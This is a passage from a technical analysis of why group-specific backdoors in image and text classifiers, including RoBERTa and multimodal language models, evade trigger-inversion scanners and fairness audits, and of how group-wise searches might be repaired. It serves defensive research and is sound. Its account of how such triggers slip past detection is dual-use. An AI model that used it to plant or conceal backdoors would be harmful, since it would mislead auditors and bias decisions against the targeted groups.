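The guarantee behind Neural Cleanse, d(t) ≤ |T|, no longer applies, because the attacker's trigger does not meet the search's requirement. The target class also no longer stands out as an outlier. In the earlier example with ten classes, a pattern of size 12 had an anomaly index of 8.0. If the search found only a pattern of size 75 instead, the index would be about 1.5, below the threshold of 2.

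An ordinary backdoor doesn't have this problem. Zheng and colleagues also trained a FairFace model with a trigger meant to work on everyone, and it succeeded on 99.92% of female faces and 99.67% of male faces. Its success rate on an even mix of the two is about 99.8%, and changing the proportions barely changes that rate.

They matter a great deal for a group-specific trigger. The table applies the formula to the two FairFace models and to the skin-lesion model that targets patients under 20.

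| Target group's share of the sample | Ordinary trigger, faces | Group-specific trigger, faces | Group-specific trigger, skin lesions by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 59.6% | 46.6% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 40.8% | 25.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 29.6% | 12.7% |
| 5% | 99.7% | 25.8% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 22.8% | 5.1% |

As the target group's share shrinks, the overall success rate approaches the rate on everyone else. A small sample may also miss the group entirely. If 5% of the available inputs come from the target group, a random sample of 20 contains none of them about 36% of the time, and the search then has almost nothing to find.

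The FairFace trigger also falls slightly short of 99% on female faces alone, but this probably isn't what hides it, because Neural Cleanse detected ordinary backdoors whose triggers had about the same success rate. The shortfall that matters comes from the male faces, and it doesn't depend much on the details of the attack. Zheng and colleagues varied the network design, the kind of trigger and the amount of poisoned data, and in every group-specific version on FairFace the trigger would flip between 56% and 64% of an even mix of male and female faces.

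*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives some independent support for this reasoning. It reports that an attacker could evade Neural Cleanse on handwritten digits by accepting a 10–30% lower success rate.

A scanner could require a lower success rate. At 55%, for example, the FairFace trigger would qualify on an even mix. But smaller patterns would then qualify for the clean classes too, so the target class might still not stand out. And if the target group made up a tenth of the sample, 55% would be far too strict. Wang and colleagues found that the exact requirement made little difference, but they were searching for triggers that worked on everyone.

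This argument rules out the attacker's own trigger as the answer to a class-wide search, but a different small pattern might still be one. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter found that backdoored classifiers respond to triggers the attacker never used. Some variation on the FairFace trigger might flip male faces as well, so whether a class-wide search fails has to be tested.

### Detection results for text

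Xue and colleagues ran such a test with PICCOLO and DBS on classifiers of toxic comments. They made 50 backdoored and 50 clean RoBERTa models for each of three kinds of backdoor: an ordinary one triggered by inserted words, an ordinary one triggered by a particular sentence structure, and one specific to comments on Jewish topics. The scanners had 20 clean comments per class and used the settings from their published code.

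| Backdoor | PICCOLO: backdoored models flagged (of 50) | PICCOLO: clean models flagged (of 50) | DBS: backdoored models flagged (of 50) | DBS: clean models flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, words | 49 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| Ordinary, sentence structure | 45 | 1 | 46 | 0 |
| Group-specific, words | 6 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

On the group-specific backdoors, PICCOLO was 54% accurate and DBS was 58% accurate, while labelling all 100 models clean would have scored 50%. PICCOLO's alarms may be no better than chance. Six of its eight alarms were on backdoored models, and eight alarms placed at random would do at least that well about 13% of the time. For DBS, that chance is under 1%, so it probably can still detect some of these backdoors, though it missed 41 of the 50.

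DBS looks for a trigger with a very low average loss, and the mixed-sample calculation suggests why it does so badly. Suppose the model gives the target class a probability of 95% on every comment that a trigger flips and 5% on every other comment. A trigger that flips 98% of the sample, like the ordinary word trigger, has an average loss of about 0.11. The group-specific trigger flips about 56% of an even mix, so its average loss is about 1.33. A high loss also makes DBS restart or raise its temperature, so DBS could reach the attacker's words and then move away from them.

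Xue and colleagues do not report how many of the 20 comments per class in these scans were about Jewish topics, so the share of comments that the trigger would have flipped could be anywhere from about 22% to 91%.

They offer a similar explanation, arguing that a trigger that works only within the target group breaks the assumption of "linear separability" behind existing scanners. This presumably means that one flat boundary in the model's internal space no longer divides triggered inputs from clean ones. They add that a scanner can't reconstruct the trigger accurately without knowing the target group.

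### Whether group-specificity is the cause

The ordinary and group-specific word triggers differed both in whom they affected and in how their words were chosen. The ordinary trigger used rare words of the kind that earlier attacks chose by hand, while Xue and colleagues optimised the group-specific trigger to widen the gap between groups. Either difference could have affected detection.

Optimising the trigger raised its success rate on the target group from 79.5% to 91.1%, which should make it easier to recover. But optimised words might also resemble the words that naturally make a comment look harmless, which could make the trigger harder to recover because scanners have trouble telling planted triggers from natural ones.

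Xue and colleagues trained a group-specific backdoor without optimising its words. Its trigger succeeded on 79.5% of target-group comments and 24.4% of others, so it would flip about 52% of an even mix of the two. They do not report scanning this version. If PICCOLO and DBS had missed it too, optimisation could not explain the misses. The opposite control, a backdoor with optimised words that worked on every group, is also missing.

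Group-specificity is the more likely cause, because DBS detected 46 of the 50 sentence-structure backdoors even though it cannot represent a sentence structure. An unfamiliar kind of trigger was not enough to hide those backdoors. Comparing results within a single test matters because PICCOLO can fail on ordinary triggers, as it did on Li, Yang and colleagues' topic classifiers. Here, it found 49 of 50 ordinary word triggers in models of the same design for the same task, so the task itself was not the difficulty.

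All the group-specific models in the test had the same design, task and target group, so the result shows only that two scanners missed one kind of group-specific backdoor. It is consistent with the mixed-sample explanation but doesn't rule out other explanations.

There is less evidence for images. Zheng and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse and ABS "struggle" to detect TrojFair, but they give no scores for either method in its usual form. The paper's only detection results come from a version of Neural Cleanse that searches each group separately. Even if the usual version did miss TrojFair in the FairFace model, the group-specific trigger might not be the reason. The model has only five classes, too few for the outlier test to be reliable, so Neural Cleanse might miss an ordinary backdoor in it as well.

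The closest published evidence for images concerns triggers that work on one class, not one demographic group. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) reports that Neural Cleanse recovered one of the paper's triggers when it worked on images of every class, but not when it worked on a single source class. Neural Cleanse also missed SSDT, another attack limited to chosen source classes, but SSDT's triggers also vary between images, which may have contributed to the miss.

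A demographic group is harder to isolate than a source class. Someone who suspects that a trigger works only on stop signs can use the class labels to search stop signs separately. In FairFace, all five age bands contain both female and male faces, so searching every pair of these classes separately would still mix the two.

### Why a fairness audit on clean inputs misses the backdoor

A fairness audit of clean inputs finds almost no sign of this kind of backdoor, even though it separates the groups.

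On the toxicity classifier, Xue and colleagues measured three differences between the two groups: accuracy, how often the model predicts a given class (the statistical parity difference), and how often it correctly recognises inputs that belong to that class (the equal opportunity difference). For comparison, they included an older attack that mislabels the target group's training data without using a trigger.

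| Model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | Statistical parity difference (points) | Equal opportunity difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.3 | 2.67 | 14.3 | 7.43 |
| Group-specific backdoor | 88.4 | 3.15 | 18.5 | 8.21 |
| Mislabelling, no trigger | 71.2 | 75.8 | 35.2 | 57.9 |

An audit would catch the mislabelling attack at once, but the backdoored model's accuracy gap is only 0.48 points wider than the clean model's when the trigger is absent. With the trigger present, the gap grows to 45.5 points. Chance alone could produce the 0.48-point difference. The test set has 9,732 comments, and even if they were split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the measured gap would be about 0.7 points. Gaps without the trigger also vary between models for other reasons. In one of Xue and colleagues' comparisons, a model with an ordinary backdoor had a gap of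 3.87 points without the trigger, wider than the group-specific model's, although the ordinary trigger affected both groups almost equally.

The statistical parity difference rose more, from 14.3 to 18.5 points. The auditor has no clean model trained on the same data, which might have made 18.5 look suspicious by comparison. On its own, the figure is hard to interpret because this measure also reflects real differences between the groups' data. If toxic comments are more common on one topic than on another, even a perfect classifier will have a statistical parity difference above zero.

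The results for images are similar. On clean faces, the accuracy gap was 0.99 points in the backdoored FairFace model and 0.96 in the clean one. The trigger raised the backdoored model's gap to 49.63. The largest increase on clean images was from 4.75 to 6.74 points, in a skin-lesion model that Zheng and colleagues trained with a network design other than ResNet-18. Their ResNet-18 model for the same task had a slightly smaller gap than its clean counterpart. In the task that targets patients under 20, the gap was 13.13 points in the clean model and 13.73 in the backdoored one. An auditor might reject either model as unfair, but the audit would give no reason to suspect that somebody had tampered with one of them.

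### Other backdoors that target groups

Other researchers have attacked fairness with triggers, but they have not tested whether trigger inversion finds the backdoors.

In 2022, before TrojFair, *Un-Fair Trojan* by Furth, Khreishah and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The model predicted 40 attributes of celebrities from photographs. The attack used a small box in the corner of the photograph as the trigger and tied a prediction to the person's sex or age. The gap between the sexes in how often the model made that prediction rose from 0.231 to 0.400, on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell from 82.2% to 80.9%. For age, the gap rose from 0.505 to 0.615.

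This required the attacker to replace the entire averaged model, which Furth and colleagues consider very difficult in practice. When the attacker controlled only 10% or 20% of the participants, the difference between the sexes was 0.227, no larger than in the untampered model. Furth and colleagues did not test a backdoor detector. In principle, this kind of trigger should be even harder to find with a class-wide search, because if it gives one answer for women and the opposite for men, it sends only half of an evenly mixed sample to either class.

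*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) attacks classifiers of abusive language, with race and gender as the protected attributes. The attack pushes the classifier to label harmless text associated with a minority group as abusive, which is the opposite direction of error from BadFair's. It is also designed to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. For one classifier of online comments, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 65.2%, while the difference between groups in how often the model predicted abuse rose only from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points. For a model whose training was meant to reduce bias, the attack raised this difference from 1.1 to 10.3 points.

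Liang and colleagues ran no detector on FABLE, though they conclude that it is hard to detect. They report overall accuracy and fairness but not the success rate for triggered inputs in each group, so readers cannot calculate how much of a mixed sample the trigger would flip. If accuracy also drops on clean text, an ordinary accuracy test might expose the attack.

In *Anchoring Bias* (August 2026), Luo and Shu extended group-specific backdoors to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The trigger combines a change spread across the whole image with text added to the question. In a model that diagnosed skin lesions, accuracy on triggered inputs was 11.3% for women and 60.5% for men.

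Luo and Shu mainly studied whether such a backdoor survives further training by an unsuspecting user. After two more rounds of training on clean data, the accuracy gap on triggered skin images was still between 27.6 and 33.0 points, depending on the training method. Their adaptations of TrojFair and BadFair to the same model started with gaps of 64.3 and 55.7 points, which fell to about 10 points or less. Further training may therefore remove much of an older group-specific backdoor, but an owner can't rely on it.

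With the new backdoor, the gap on clean skin images was 8.4 points when the attacker first released the model and below 1.5 points after the two rounds. Someone who audited the model on arrival might have noticed the larger gap. However, the adapted TrojFair and BadFair models had similar gaps at that stage, and without a figure for a clean model, it is unclear how much of the gap the backdoors caused.

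Luo and Shu tested spectral signatures, a defence that filters out training examples with unusual internal representations, and fine-pruning, which removes neurons. At the last stage of one experiment, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate on the target group from 94.8% to 76.6%, and the accuracy gap on triggered inputs from 14.6 to 5.7 points. Luo and Shu say that a 5.7-point gap would typically be enough for a fairness audit to flag the model, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to measure it. Neither defence reconstructs the trigger, so these results do not show whether a search could find it.

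## Searching group by group

A defender who knows which group each clean input belongs to can search for a trigger in each group separately. The search on the target group then excludes the other groups' inputs, on which the trigger fails. This approach extends an older one for triggers that work only on some source classes.

### Searching pairs of classes

A trigger that works only on stop signs can escape a class-wide search for the same reason as one tied to a demographic group. Wang and colleagues suggest running Neural Cleanse separately for every pair of source and target classes. Each search uses only images from the source class, and the usual outlier test compares the sizes of the reconstructed triggers across all pairs. Their only test of this method was on a handwritten-digit model whose backdoor affected a single pair of digits, and they report that it detected the backdoor.

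A model with N classes has N(N − 1) such pairs, which is 90 for ten digits and 1,806 for 43 traffic signs. Wang and colleagues say that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation from a factor of N to log N, but they don't describe one. If such an algorithm began by pooling half the source classes, the mixed-sample problem would return, because the trigger would fail on most of the pooled images.

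Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a whole method on pairs. It targets patterns too faint for people to notice, which an attacker adds to the pixel values instead of pasting over them. For each source class s and target class t, it looks for the smallest change v that meets this condition:

(share of class s images that the model assigns to t after adding v) ≥ π

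The scanner chooses π. As in Neural Cleanse, a backdoor from s to t should make this change unusually small.

Some pairs of classes are easy to confuse without any backdoor. The method therefore takes into account how often the model already confuses each pair. It also allows for the number of pairs, since the smallest of 90 patterns will look unusually small even in a clean model. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, explain the calculation, which they reuse there to find poisoned training images. They take the reciprocal of each pattern's size, so that small patterns get large values. For each possible target class, they fit a curve to the values for all the other target classes. If G is the probability that an ordinary pair falls below the largest value for the class under test, and there are K classes, the chance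 of seeing a value at least that large is:

1 − G^(K − 1)

They then make a similar correction for testing K classes. Suppose only one ordinary pair in 1,000 would give a pattern this small. With ten classes, there is about a 9% chance that at least one of the 90 pairs would give one (1 − 0.999⁹⁰), so the result would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

### Spending computation on the likely pairs

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced K-Arm, the trigger search that concentrates on promising classes, in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*. For a model with N classes, there are N possible searches for ordinary backdoors and N(N − 1) for backdoors that link one pair of classes, or N² in total. A model with 1,000 classes would therefore require a million searches. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must use past results to decide which of several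 slot machines, or "arms", to play next.

K-Arm first discards unlikely candidates. A model trained on images that carry the trigger also learns to associate the target class with the ordinary features in those images, so the target class may score fairly high even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a pair of source and target classes only if the target class ranks in the top quarter of the model's scores for at least 90% of the clean images from the source class. A looser version for ordinary backdoors cut the candidates from 1,000 to 20 on models trained on ImageNet.

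Every remaining candidate then gets two rounds of optimisation. A round ends when the search finds a smaller pattern that still works on 99% of the images, or after ten passes through the data without finding one. K-Arm then picks one candidate for each further round. It favours candidates whose patterns are shrinking quickly or are already small, but 30% of the time it picks at random. The random picks allow further optimisation of a target class that does poorly at first, as many do. In samples of 100 backdoored models from each of four TrojAI rounds, the true target had the smallest pattern in only 60–70% of models after the first two rounds of optimisation, but this share eventually reached about 90%.

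K-Arm's last component separates planted patterns from natural ones by searching in both directions. If two classes look alike, a small pattern can turn the first into the second, and another small pattern can usually do the reverse. A backdoor normally works in only one direction. In one clean TrojAI model, the search found a small pattern that turned one artificial traffic sign into another. But this pattern resembled the symbol on the second sign, and the reverse search found a pattern of similar size.

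The table shows what each component contributed in TrojAI rounds 2 to 4, on clean models and models with patch triggers.

| Method | Accuracy | Average time per model (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | about 32,000 |
| K-Arm | 76–82% | about 1,770 |
| K-Arm, discarding unlikely candidates first | 75–80% | about 140 |
| The same, with the search in both directions | 89–91% | about 280 |

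Neural Cleanse searched more thoroughly but was less accurate. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the long search, which on clean classes turns up many small natural patterns that behave like triggers. Two other exhaustive methods, TABOR and DLTND, raised a huge number of false alarms for the same reason. Group-wise scanning could also raise more false alarms, because it multiplies the number of searches.

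### Splitting the inputs by group

Zheng and colleagues assume that the scanner knows which attribute the attacker might use, such as sex, but not which group is the target. They modify Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger for each group in each class. In the most natural reading, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the clean inputs by class and by group.
2. Choose a target class and a group, and take that group's inputs from all the other classes.
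3. Find the smallest pattern that sends at least 99% of these inputs to the target class.
4. Repeat this for every combination of target class and group.
5. Apply the outlier test to the sizes and flag the model if one is unusually small.

For example, the search for the backdoor planted in the FairFace model would use only female faces from the four older age bands and look for a pattern that makes the model classify them in the 0–9 band.

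Let d(t, g) be the size of the smallest pattern that works for target class t on group g, and |T| the size of the attacker's trigger. If the trigger works on at least 99% of group g, then:

d(t, g) ≤ |T|

When a small trigger works on only one group, a search limited to that group is certain to have a small pattern to find, while a search across all groups is not. Searches on the other groups should still need large patterns for the same target class.

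FairFace has five age bands and two sexes, which makes 10 searches. The ISIC skin-lesion data has eight conditions and five age groups, which makes 40. Zheng and colleagues' wording could also mean that the scanner separates the source classes too, which would take 40 searches for FairFace (5 × 4 × 2) and 280 for ISIC (8 × 7 × 5). Separating them would catch triggers confined to one group within one class, but it would divide the same clean images among many more searches.

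At the 14.6 seconds per class that Wang and colleagues measured on their YouTube Face model, 40 searches would take about ten minutes, so computation is not the main obstacle at this scale. A scheduler like K-Arm's would become useful for models with many classes or for scans that check several attributes.

### Results for images and text

Zheng and colleagues tested the modified Neural Cleanse on 10 backdoored and 10 clean ResNet-18 models for each of their three datasets.

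| Dataset | Attribute | Backdoored models flagged (of 10) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Sex | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin lesions) | Skin colour | 8 | 6 | 60% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | Age | 7 | 7 | 50% |
| Total | | 21 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 53% |

The search flagged 70% of the backdoored models and 63% of the clean ones. If 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, flagging a model would raise the probability that it had one from 1% to only 1.1%, and not flagging it would lower the probability to 0.8%.

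The 21 detections may not all be real either. If false alarms are as common in backdoored models as in clean ones, they alone would account for flags on about 19 of the 30 backdoored models. Zheng and colleagues don't report whether the alarms identified the right group and target class, which would have shown which detections were real.

For text, Xue and colleagues modified PICCOLO in the same way and tested it on 10 clean and 10 backdoored classifiers of toxic comments. It labelled 14 of the 20 (70%) correctly. They don't say how many of the six errors were false alarms. If all of them were, the scan caught every backdoor and might be useful for choosing which models to examine further. If none were, an alarm would be strong evidence of a backdoor, though the scan would have missed six of the ten.

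Twenty models are too few to measure accuracy well. With 14 correct out of 20 (70%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, which is consistent with both guessing and a fairly good scanner. Random guessing would get at least 14 right about 6% of the time. The class-wide PICCOLO scored 54% on a separate set of 100 models. If splitting by group made no difference, a gap as large as that between 54% and 70% would still arise nearly one time in five.

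The image results are a little more informative because there are 60 models. If it makes sense to pool the three tasks, the interval for overall accuracy is about 41% to 65%, so the scanner could be slightly useful but not very accurate. Accuracy was 60% on Fitzpatrick17k and 50% on the other two datasets, but that is a difference of only two models, which is too small to be meaningful.

The clearest result is the high false alarm rate, with an interval whose lower end is about 46%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ordinary Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 clean models. Those models had ten classes and a different task, so the comparison is loose, but the wide gap suggests that splitting by group creates false alarms or that the method is poorly suited to these tasks.

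A better test, with about 50 models, half of them backdoored, could usually distinguish an accuracy of 70% from guessing. Measuring a false alarm rate of around 10% to within five percentage points would take about 140 clean models.

### Why correct group labels are not enough

Neither paper investigates why its group-wise search does so badly, so the explanations below are inferences from how the search works and from results on other backdoors.

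The number of searches is the simplest possible explanation for the false alarms. If trigger sizes follow a normal curve, 40 independent searches of a clean model would produce at least one false outlier about 60% of the time, close to the 7 of 10 clean ISIC models that the scan flagged. With 10 searches the chance is about 21%, which doesn't fully explain the 6 of 10 clean FairFace models flagged. A spread estimated from only ten sizes is unreliable, which would add some false alarms. The sizes also may not follow a normal curve, since Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 1,283 classes in the clean YouTube Face model.

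Splitting the data also leaves fewer images for each search. A pattern that flips every image in a set also flips every image in any subset, so the smallest pattern for the subset cannot be larger than the smallest for the full set. Xiang and colleagues cite experiments on models without a backdoor in which the smallest change grew with the number of images it had to flip. A planted trigger works on almost every image in the target group, so it need not grow as the scanner adds more images from that group. Small samples therefore shrink the natural patterns towards the size of a planted trigger.

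Suppose a scanner has 20 images for each of the eight ISIC conditions. A class-wide search for one target class uses the 140 images of the other seven. If 5% of the patients are under 20 years old, the search for that group uses only about seven images. It will probably find a smaller pattern than the searches for older patients, even if the model treats all ages alike, and the outlier test may mistake this effect of sample size for a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues do not say how many clean images each group had.

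The trigger can also flip too few images to meet the search's requirement. This probably matters little for the FairFace trigger, but the ISIC trigger works on only 88.90% of patients under 20. To be accepted, a pattern must flip about ten more images in every hundred than the ISIC trigger does, and it may have to be considerably larger to do so.

Small samples make this requirement stricter, because with fewer than 100 images "at least 99%" means all of them. If results are independent across images, the FairFace trigger would flip every image in a random sample of 20 about 56% of the time, and the ISIC trigger only about 10% of the time. The search may still find a variation on the trigger that works better than the original, as it did for Wang and colleagues, although their original triggers were more reliable than these two.

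Some groups may be easier to misclassify than others, even in a model without a backdoor. If less accurate predictions are easier to change, the search will find smaller patterns for the group with lower accuracy. In Zheng and colleagues' clean models, the accuracy gap between age groups on ISIC was far wider than the gap between the sexes on FairFace. But the scan flagged almost as many clean FairFace models as clean ISIC models, so differences in accuracy can't be the main cause of the false alarms in all three tasks.

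A model that is equally accurate across demographic groups may still respond differently to altered inputs from each group. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, argue that hidden demographic biases are common in trained models. They altered photographs of faces so that an existing classifier of explicit images responded in systematically different ways to different demographic groups, although nobody had tampered with the classifier. A pattern with unequal effects on two groups is therefore not by itself proof of tampering. The result does not show that a group-wise search would flag this classifier, because such alterations need not be small patches and a shift in the model's scores need not change its label.

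Natural differences between groups can cause missed backdoors as well as false alarms, depending on how the scanner compares the sizes. Suppose that a model has five classes and the searches produce these invented sizes:

| Group | Sizes for the five target classes |
|---|---|
| Women | 35, 60, 62, 66, 68 |
| Men | 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 |

The pattern of size 35 comes from a backdoor. Over all ten sizes, the median is 79 and the median absolute deviation is 16, so the pattern's anomaly index is 44 ÷ (1.4826 × 16), or about 1.9. The test misses it because the gap between the sexes increases the deviation. Among the women's sizes alone, the median is 62 and the deviation is 4, so the index is about 4.6.

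With five groups, the same comparison can raise a false alarm on a clean model. If the trigger sizes for four age groups are around 90, with a median absolute deviation of 5, and those for the fifth are all about 60, each of the fifth group's classes has an index of about 4.

Zheng and colleagues could have narrowed down these explanations by running the group-wise search on models with ordinary backdoors. An ordinary trigger works on every group, so if the search had missed those backdoors too, the cause would be the sample sizes or the outlier test, not the group-specific trigger. They report neither such a test nor the sizes of the patterns they recovered. Xue and colleagues give even less detail about their modified PICCOLO, which searches for words and doesn't use Neural Cleanse's 99% rule. Small samples and natural differences between topics could affect it too.

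### Possible repairs

Several changes to the group-wise search follow from these explanations. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues report trying them.

The easiest change is to accept a lower success rate within each group. At 85%, a pattern would have to flip 17 of 20 images. The ISIC trigger would pass about 83% of the time, compared with about 10% under the 99% rule. But as in a class-wide search, the lower requirement would also let smaller patterns qualify for clean classes.

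The trigger's success rate is also unknown in advance. One option is to run each search at several required success rates, such as 80%, 90% and 99%, and see how the pattern's size changes. For a backdoored class, the pattern should stay small until the required rate passes the trigger's actual rate and then grow sharply, while for a clean class it should grow more steadily. This would add still more comparisons, and a sharp rise based on 20 images is weak evidence because each image changes the success rate by five percentage points.

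Using the same number of images for every group would remove the advantage that natural patterns have in small groups. The samples would also need the same mix of source classes, because some conditions may be rare in young patients, and a search over a few kinds of lesion is easier than one over many. The smallest group then limits the sample size for all the others. If it has seven images, every search can use only seven, and natural patterns will be small in every group. Repeating the searches on different random samples would show how much the pattern sizes vary by chance, but only new images from the small group would solve the problem.

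Comparing sizes only within a group would account for natural differences between groups, as in the example with women and men. But with five classes, the outlier test would have only five sizes to compare, and it would be useless with two. Xiang and colleagues' correction for the number of pairs could also be adapted to the number of groups. This would reduce the false alarms from running 40 searches, as long as the scanner has enough ordinary sizes to estimate the curve.

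K-Arm's filter for unlikely candidates helps less in these tasks. In a model with five classes, the top quarter contains only the highest-scoring class, which is nearly always the correct one if the model is accurate. The filter would therefore discard the attacker's target class along with the rest. Shen and colleagues report no results with the filter for TrojAI's first round, where the models also had five classes.

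Calibrating on clean models would address most of the problems. The scanner would train clean models for the same task, run the same searches on them with the same numbers of images, and learn the normal trigger size for each combination of class and group. A group that is naturally easy to misclassify would have a lower normal size, so it would not cause an alarm. Calibration would also work with only two classes.

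Calibration can be practical even with many searches, because the scanner can reduce each model to one number, which measures how far its most unusual trigger size is from the normal size for that class and group. The scanner can then compare the suspect model's number with those of 19 comparable clean models that it did not use to set the normal sizes. If the suspect model is also clean, its number has a 1 in 20 chance of being the most extreme.

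The models used for calibration may not be comparable to the supplier's. The supplier may have used different data or a different network design, and either could change the pattern sizes. Xiang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has example models already known to be clean or backdoored. Calibration makes most sense for an auditor who can train rough versions of a model but not one good enough to replace it. K-Arm used a simple form of calibration. It flagged TrojAI models whose smallest pattern had a size below 300, and Shen and colleagues examined the effect of this threshold on 40 models whose status they knew. A group-wise version might need a different threshold for each group.

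A more ambitious repair would change what the search looks for. The modified Neural Cleanse checks whether a pattern flips the group it is searching, but not whether it leaves the others alone. The scanner could instead minimise:

L(g) + μ·U(g) + λ·|m|

L(g) is the average loss for the target class, as in the ordinary search, but on inputs from group g. U(g) is the average loss on inputs from all other groups, measured against the labels the model gave them before the scanner added the pattern. It is low when the pattern leaves those labels unchanged. μ sets the weight of U(g), and λ·|m| penalises the pattern's size as before.

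The FairFace model shows why this could help. Suppose the model gives 95% probability to whichever label it chooses and, when a pattern changes the label, 5% to the original one. The attacker's trigger flips 22.06% of male faces, so U would be about 0.70. A natural pattern that flips 99% of both sexes would have a U of about 2.97. The loss on female faces would be nearly the same, about 0.14 for the trigger and 0.08 for the natural pattern. With μ set to 1 and patterns of equal size, the new objective would clearly favour the trigger, while the ordinary one would slightly favour the natural pattern.

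It would also suit triggers that miss the 99% rule. Of Zheng and colleagues' three ResNet-18 attacks, the ISIC trigger has the lowest success rate on its target group but the largest difference between groups, at 84.6 percentage points. The difference for FairFace is 75.1 points.

Comparing the groups would serve much the same purpose as K-Arm's search in both directions, since a natural pattern should often work on both groups. But small patterns leave most labels unchanged, so the extra term would do little to stop the search from exploiting peculiarities of a few images in a small group. Cerreta and Costa's results suggest that some clean models may also contain patterns that affect one group more than another. Calibrating on clean models would still help decide how large a difference is suspicious.

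The scanner can check for the first of these problems by testing the recovered pattern on new images from both groups. With 50 new images per group, the difference between the FairFace trigger's two success rates would have a standard error of about six points, so a real difference of 75 points would be easy to detect. A pattern that only fit a few images would lose most of its effect on the target group. This check needs no change to the search, and a scanner could apply it to any pattern the modified Neural Cleanse recovers.

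Penalising a trigger's effects on other groups would make the search less likely to find ordinary backdoors, which affect everyone. The scanner would therefore also have to run a class-wide search and allow for false alarms from both searches.

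## Obtaining group labels, or scanning without them

To search group by group, a defender must know which attribute the attacker may have used, such as sex or religion, and which group each clean input belongs to. The defender does not need to know which group is the target. In the FairFace model, for example, a defender who had sorted the photographs by sex could search both sexes, which doubles the work. If the defender suspected the wrong attribute and sorted the photographs by race, every group would contain both women and men.

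Zheng and colleagues assume that the scanner has both the attribute and the labels. Xue and colleagues call the same dependence a weakness of their modified PICCOLO. They write that the method assumes "attackers can accurately identify sensitive attributes", but they presumably meant defenders, since the attacker plays no part in the scan.

### Where group labels come from

Sometimes the group label is already on record. The ISIC skin images come with each patient's age, which Zheng and colleagues used to sort patients into five bands. Models that work on tabular data, such as some credit models, may take the attribute as an input. But a clinic that records age and sex often has no reason to record religion, and photographs from the internet usually come without personal details.

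People's own answers are the best evidence of how they identify, but a backdoor follows the grouping in the attacker's training data, which may differ. Zheng and colleagues count skin as dark above grade 4 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest), but someone else scanning the model might reasonably include grade 4. If half the images in that person's dark-skin group were grade 4 and the model treated them like images of lighter skin, the trigger would flip predictions for only about 53% of the group instead of 94%, even though every grade was correct.

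Human annotators can label photographs that have no records. Kärkkäinen and Joo, who built FairFace, had three crowd workers judge the race, sex and age group of each face, and accepted a label if at least two agreed. If each worker judged sex correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time, but in practice an ambiguous face may mislead all three. The labels also show only how a person looks to others, although that may be more useful here than the person's own answer, because the model also receives only the photograph.

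An attribute classifier, a separate model that predicts sex or race, is cheaper than annotators but can be much less accurate for some groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial classifiers that predicted sex from photographs. The highest error rate among the three was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Newer classifiers may do better, but an overall accuracy figure could still hide such a gap. Whoever runs the scan can check the classifier's accuracy by hand-labelling a sample from each predicted group. If the true accuracy in a group is 90%, a sample of 100 inputs gives an estimate with a standard error of three percentage points.

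For text, a scanner can search for identity terms such as "Jewish" or "synagogue", which finds comments that mention a group openly but misses nicknames, misspellings and coded references. This matters for a toxicity filter because abusive commenters may disguise their words to get past it. A term can also appear in a comment that is mainly about something else. In BadFair's toxicity task, a comment's group is the one it discusses, so knowing the author's religion would not help.

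### How label errors affect the search

The formula for a mixed sample also covers mislabelled inputs. If a share q of the inputs labelled as the target group really belong to it, the trigger flips q·a + (1 − q)·b of them, where a and b are its success rates on the target group and on everyone else. If 90% of the faces labelled female really are female, the FairFace trigger flips 0.9 × 97.13% + 0.1 × 22.06%, or about 90%, of them.

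The table applies the formula to four of the group-specific backdoors.

| Share of the labelled group that belongs to it | Faces, by sex | Skin lesions, by skin colour | Skin lesions, by age | Toxic comments, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.1% | 93.6% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| 95% | 93.4% | 89.5% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| 90% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.2% |
| 80% | 82.1% | 77.3% | 72.0% | 77.2% |
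| 50% | 59.6% | 53.0% | 46.6% | 56.5% |

These figures hold only if mislabelled inputs respond like typical members of the other group. They may respond more like the target group, since a man whom a classifier mistakes for a woman may have features that the backdoored model also associates with women. In that case, the errors would do less harm than the table suggests.

Even a few labeling errors matter under Neural Cleanse's 99% rule. If 90% of the labels are correct, the chance that the FairFace trigger flips all of a random sample of 20 faces labeled female drops from about 56% to 11%. Accepting patterns that flip at least 17 of the 20 would raise the trigger's chance of passing to about 85%.

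Labels are hardest to get right for small groups. If a classifier is 95% accurate on every group and the target group makes up 50 of 1,000 photographs, it correctly labels about 47 or 48 members but wrongly includes a similar number of the other 950 people. The search then runs on a roughly even mix of members and non-members.

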